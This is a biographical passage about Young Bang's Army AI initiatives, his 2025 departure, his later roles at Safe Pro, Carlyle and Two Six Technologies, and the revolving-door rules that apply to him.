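In March 2024 Bang announced a plan to give the Army a single approach to AI. His office would spend 100 days identifying obstacles to adopting AI and then 500 days acting on the results. Breaking Defense gave May as the month of the plan's approval, but this was evidently a slip, because the article appeared in April and described the plan as already in its second month. Volkwine, Defense One and a later Breaking Defense article, *Break and counter* (2024), all give March, and *Break and counter* has the first phase ending in June.

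The plan's first named effort was #DefendAI, which dealt with the risks of models from outside the Army. Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024) reported that Bang and Swanson presented it on 22 May 2024. Officials said ChatGPT had suggested the name. Weapons and battlefield systems would need protections designed for each use. Accounting systems and public websites could share protections with similar systems, while isolated or internal tools might need only the light checks already built into Linchpin.

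On 31 July the Army asked industry to comment on a first version of the framework. Bang said his team had identified about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls against them. He said commanders would use the framework to decide whether a model was safe enough for a weapon.

In December 2024, Swanson explained in *The Calculus of Caution* why the Army would not apply every control to every model. Each control takes time and money, she wrote, and low-risk systems do not need the strongest protections. Program managers would assess their own systems and choose protections to match the risk. But those managers are also responsible for cost and schedule, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. Swanson did not say who would check their assessments.

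In August 2024 Bang added #BreakAI, which was about testing. He asked how the Army could test a system when nobody knew what it would do. He thought the question would become more pressing as the field moved toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a human. "You can't test it the way that we test deterministic models," he said. In October, according to MeriTalk, he told an audience that software is deterministic and algorithms are probabilistic.

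The distinction is slightly oversimplified. Many image-recognition models always give the same answer for the same picture. They are still hard to test, because testers cannot try every picture a model will process or work out from its parameters how it will respond to the rest. This was already true of the models the Army was buying in 2024.

If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. That result applies only to pictures of the same kind, so it would not cover the yellow square. No test of this sort can achieve Swanson's aim that the Army be "totally confident" a model would give soldiers the right answer.

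Bang asked industry for help and offered no method of his own. The gap remained in April 2026, when Courtney found that the Pentagon's testing manual did not require testers to attack a model as a formal step. A model could therefore pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool.

#CounterAI, announced alongside #BreakAI, was about enemies' use of AI and how to protect the Army's own systems from attack. Bang spoke of giving soldiers an advantage of "five seconds, a minute, 10 minutes". Swanson said #DefendAI dealt more with problems that came with outsourced AI, and #CounterAI with hostile threats. Data poisoning would seem to belong to both. The Army kept part of #CounterAI's work secret, which makes it the hardest of the efforts to judge from outside.

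The 500 days ended between November 2025 and early January 2026, depending on whether they began in June or August 2024. The Army does not appear to have published a final report. The Army had produced a first version of the #DefendAI framework, but Swanson's office was still building it in December 2024. Bang left soon afterward. By the summer of 2025 an acting official held Swanson's post, according to a staff list from DVIDS, the military's media service.

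New leaders then set other priorities. In September 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll launched Project ARIA to supply AI models to soldiers in the field, automate budgeting work and manage supply chains, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The next month Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, who ran the intelligence and sensor programs, said Linchpin would probably get a new name. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army planned to consolidate Linchpin under its next-generation network, though Chaney did not expect the Army to abandon the capability.

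As of December 2025, AI had yet to reach most soldiers in combat units, according to the Army article *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025).

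## Departure in 2025 and return to industry

Bang left the Army early in 2025, around the end of the Biden administration, but the exact date does not appear to be public. As a noncareer appointee, he could expect to leave when the administration ended on 20 January. That was also the Army secretary's last day in office, according to *Secretary Wormuth's Farewell Message to the Force* (Wormuth, 2025). On 3 March, Safe Pro Group announced Bang's appointment and called him a former official.

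Two weeks later, Lyons-Burt (2025) wrote in *Young Bang Has Left DOD* that Bang had spent "nearly three years at the Pentagon". That fits any departure date in the period, since even by 20 January he had served two years and ten months in the post. Neither account gives a reason for his departure or mentions a dismissal or dispute. The change of administration is enough to explain it.

### New leaders and a new structure

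Officials already in the office took over at first. Patrick Mason, who ran its work on defense exports, performed the duties of the assistant secretary. Kirsten Taylor, who handled plans, programs and resources, became acting principal deputy. Both kept their existing jobs, according to the staff list in Army AL&T's *Globally Engaged Acquisition Enterprise* (2025), the spring issue of the Army's acquisition magazine. Procurement and sustainment also had acting heads. Swanson, one of the main people behind the policies of Bang's years, was still in charge of data, engineering and software and could continue those policies for at least a few months.

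Jesse Tolleson became acting assistant secretary on 5 May 2025. According to *Jesse Tolleson Named Acting Assistant Secretary of the Army* (Jamison, 2025), he came from the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, where he had been the lead Republican staff member for the Army's budget. Before that he had worked for General Motors' defense business and spent about two decades with the House Armed Services Committee. He knew the separate budget accounts that had frustrated Army software managers because he had worked in Congress, which controlled them.

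Brent Ingraham, a Pentagon acquisition official, became Bush's permanent successor. The Senate confirmed him on 18 September in a 51–47 party-line vote, and he was sworn in the following Monday, according to *Brent Ingraham sworn in as next Army acquisition chief* (Schere, 2025). He was the fourth person to run Army acquisition that year, including Bush. Bang's 500-day AI plan was supposed to be under way during these changes.

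According to Schere, Ingraham's answers to the Senate echoed calls by the Army secretary and chief of staff to move away from long-term programs of record. Bang's office had treated program-of-record status as an achievement for Project Linchpin because it offered steady funding. The new leaders worried more about being tied to technology that was no longer useful.

The Army began regrouping its program offices in early October 2025, about two weeks after Ingraham arrived, so others must have done much of the planning. Each of the six portfolio acquisition executives took responsibility for one of these areas, as the U.S. Army listed them:

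- fires, meaning artillery and missiles;
- ground maneuver;
- air maneuver;
- command and control, including ways to disrupt an enemy's;
- sustainment and ammunition;
- protection, including defense against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Under the old structure, a program manager who wanted to change a product might have had to persuade one organization to rewrite the requirement, another to amend the contract and a third to test the result. The new executives are accountable for all three jobs. Each has a senior contracting official who can award contracts, and other parts of the Army assign people to support the portfolio. The Army expected the arrangement to reach its first working stage in January 2026.

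The executives still report to two superiors, the Army's new Transformation and Training Command on requirements and the ASA(ALT) on acquisition. The two could disagree about what a product should do or how soon soldiers need it.

The 2024 directive called for shorter software requirements. The reorganization goes further by making one executive responsible for both the requirement and the product. It does not change the separate research and maintenance accounts.

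Ingraham also created an office called the Pathway for Innovation and Technology, which reports directly to him. Its job is to look widely for new technology, take calculated risks and expand the projects that work. Bang had pursued a similar aim through prize competitions and the small-business program.

### Safe Pro, Carlyle and Two Six

Bang's first announced position after the Army was chairman of Safe Pro Group's new strategic advisory board. The company sells protective gear, drone services and AI software that looks for landmines and unexploded munitions in drone photographs. Soldiers can receive the software's warnings on mobile devices, vehicle displays and battlefield networks. Bang was to lead the plan for selling the software, find partners among large defense contractors and get the US military to adopt it on a large scale.

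The software's main attraction is speed. The company said it had analyzed more than a million drone images, at less than a fifth of a second each, and located over 22,000 explosive threats across 4,758 hectares. A person who needed two minutes per image would take about 35,000 hours to do the same work, or more than seventeen years in a full-time job.

These figures don't include how many mines the software missed, which is what a soldier about to cross a field most needs to know. The company also stressed the software's use in Ukraine. The software would need separate tests in other landscapes, for the same reason Patel warned against using a European model in the Pacific.

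Bang called the software a "game-changer" and said it had been proven in Ukraine. As an Army official, he had asked companies to explain what their models were made of. He gave no such detail about this software, though a press release would not usually include it. Safe Pro has since upgraded the software to work where drones have no GPS signal, for use in Army exercises in 2026. It is unclear whether Bang was involved in the upgrade or still chairs the board, as reports of his later appointments do not mention Safe Pro.

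He next became an operating executive at Carlyle, a global investment firm that uses investors' money to buy companies and finance large projects. Operating executives at such firms are usually experienced managers who advise on how to run the companies the firm owns, or on which ones to buy. *Former Deputy ASALT Young Bang Appointed President of Two Six Technologies* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) places the job between his Army and Two Six positions but gives no starting date or duties.

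Bang may have worked on an Army data center project at Carlyle. A May 2026 item in WashingtonExec's *The Carlyle Group*, a page of trade news about the firm, credits him with "helping advance a first-of-its-kind Army data center initiative". Two months earlier, the Army had chosen Carlyle for exclusive talks about a data center on some 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under the deal, which was not final, Carlyle would pay for, build and run the center on land the Army wasn't fully using, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). This may be the project mentioned in the WashingtonExec item, but no source confirms it, and the Army's announcement does not mention Bang.

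In December 2025 Bang became executive vice president and special adviser at Two Six Technologies, which Carlyle has owned since 2021. He may have held his jobs at Carlyle and Two Six simultaneously for a time. Defense Advancement's *AI for Defense Summit 2026 Returns to Washington DC* lists him as a speaker at a September 2026 event under both his Carlyle title and his earlier Two Six title, but the Two Six title was out of date by then, so the Carlyle one may have been too.

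Two Six has about 900 employees and sells mainly to the military and intelligence agencies. In an account of its year, Two Six Technologies (2026) described several kinds of product:

- TrustedKeep encrypts individual pieces of data. It follows an approach called zero trust, in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting everyone already inside.
- IKE helps commanders make decisions and direct operations across several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace.
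- Its electronic systems combine data from sensors.
- Its information business delivers what the company calls "precision effects" to audiences around the world, including in places that are hard to reach. In plainer terms, it tries to influence what chosen groups of people think.

The company is also the only supplier on contracts with a combined ceiling of more than $1.5 billion. Agencies can place orders under these contracts without holding a new competition. The ceiling is the most that agencies may spend, so it is a poor guide to the company's actual sales.

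Two Six made Bang its president on 14 April 2026, under chief executive Joe Logue. Bang runs the digital, electronics and research teams. He is responsible for their performance on existing contracts, building relationships with defense and intelligence customers, and bringing in more work, according to Intelligence Community News' *Two Six announces senior exec promotions*.

Two colleagues were promoted on the same day. Amy Dalton, the chief operating officer, took charge of corporate functions such as contracts, business development and staffing. Becky Fair, the chief product officer, directs the company's hardware and software products. Bang's role therefore resembles his consulting career, which combined client relationships and delivery, more than managing a product over many years.

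Bang said in a statement to Lyons-Burt that he was enthusiastic about creating "exquisite (non-kinetic) capabilities for the warfighter". Non-kinetic capabilities work without physical force, for example by breaking into a network, jamming a signal or influencing an audience. This field is narrower than his work in the Army, where his office also bought tanks and ammunition.

### Statements since leaving office

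Bang has made several public appearances since leaving the Army, but few of his remarks have been published. In March 2025, Lyons-Burt promised in a headline that Bang would talk candidly about AI at an industry summit. The article was partly an advertisement, because its publisher, Executive Mosaic, also organizes these events and was still selling tickets. It also wrongly described #DefendAI, a framework for managing risk, as an effort to produce algorithms.

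After his speech, Bang told Executive Mosaic's chief executive that AI was advancing so fast that organizations had to work out how to use it in their missions, according to GovCon Wire's paraphrase. The paraphrased remark is less specific than most of what he said in office and does not mention data poisoning or testing, the subjects on which he had pressed companies hardest a year earlier.

At a technology conference in Washington in 2025, Bang again discussed outdated acquisition processes, machine learning in logistics and the use of commercial AI in defense systems, according to GovCIO Media's *Accelerating Army Innovation with AI, Acquisition Reform*. He also discussed leadership and defense technology for 43 minutes in Federal News Network's *The future of defense IT* (2025), a podcast released on 27 May.

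While he was an executive vice president at Two Six Technologies, Bang joined Steve Wallace, the chief technology officer of the Pentagon's information systems agency, for a video discussion. According to Two Six's *Young Bang Featured in WashingtonExec Video Panel on Driving Information Advantage*, they talked about AI, sharing information with allies, moving new technology from experiments into use, and quantum-resistant cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. Two Six sells secure communications, so it had a commercial interest in quantum-resistant cryptography.

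The latest of these items is the WashingtonExec profile of 31 May 2026, which named him a finalist for an award for company officers. According to its headline, he wants soldiers to have new technology in days instead of months. That is realistic for some software, but equipment that has to be manufactured will take longer.

### Rules on moving between government and industry

Federal law lets former officials join companies that sell to the government, but it restricts their contact with the government on those companies' behalf. The main rule is section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute. The table shows how its limits apply to Bang, assuming he left on 20 January 2025. If he left later, the first two limits would also end later, by up to six weeks.

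| Limit | What he may not do on behalf of someone else | End date |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Contact the Army to seek official action on any matter | 20 January 2026 |
| Two years | Try to influence any federal agency on a contract or other specific matter that was under his responsibility during his last year | 20 January 2027 |
| Permanent | Try to influence any federal agency on a contract or other specific matter in which he played a substantial personal part | None, as long as the matter lasts |

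The one-year limit applies to senior executives paid above a certain level, which a principal deputy's pay would normally exceed. The Army counts as a separate agency for this purpose, so the limit would not have stopped Bang from approaching the Navy or the Air Force.

Suppose a company wants to sell the Army a new radio and hires a former deputy in his first month out of office. Under section 207, he can explain how Army buyers think and help the company improve its offer, but he cannot call the program manager and urge her to buy the radio. After a year he can, unless the call concerns a particular contract that he or his staff had handled. This exception does not cover general policies, such as the software directive. A defense law passed in 2017 separately bans lobbying the Defense Department for one or two years, depending on the official's rank.

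If Bang left with the administration, his one-year limit ended within weeks of his arrival at Two Six and almost three months before he became president. The two-year limit would still apply in December 2026.

Bang was also subject to an ethics pledge that President Biden had required of political appointees since January 2021. Until 8 March 2024, two years after he took office, it barred him from working on contracts and other specific matters directly and substantially related to any employer or client he had in the two years before his appointment. The pledge therefore covered Atlas Research but not Booz Allen, which he had left in 2018.

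For senior officials leaving government, the pledge lengthened the ban on contacting their former agency from one year to two. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This appears to have freed earlier signers from the extra year, but the statutory limits remained.

Booz Allen was among the recipients of Project Linchpin's first awards in 2023, more than four years after Bang left the firm. Published accounts of the awards, including Breaking Defense's, do not connect him with the selection or allege that he broke any rule.
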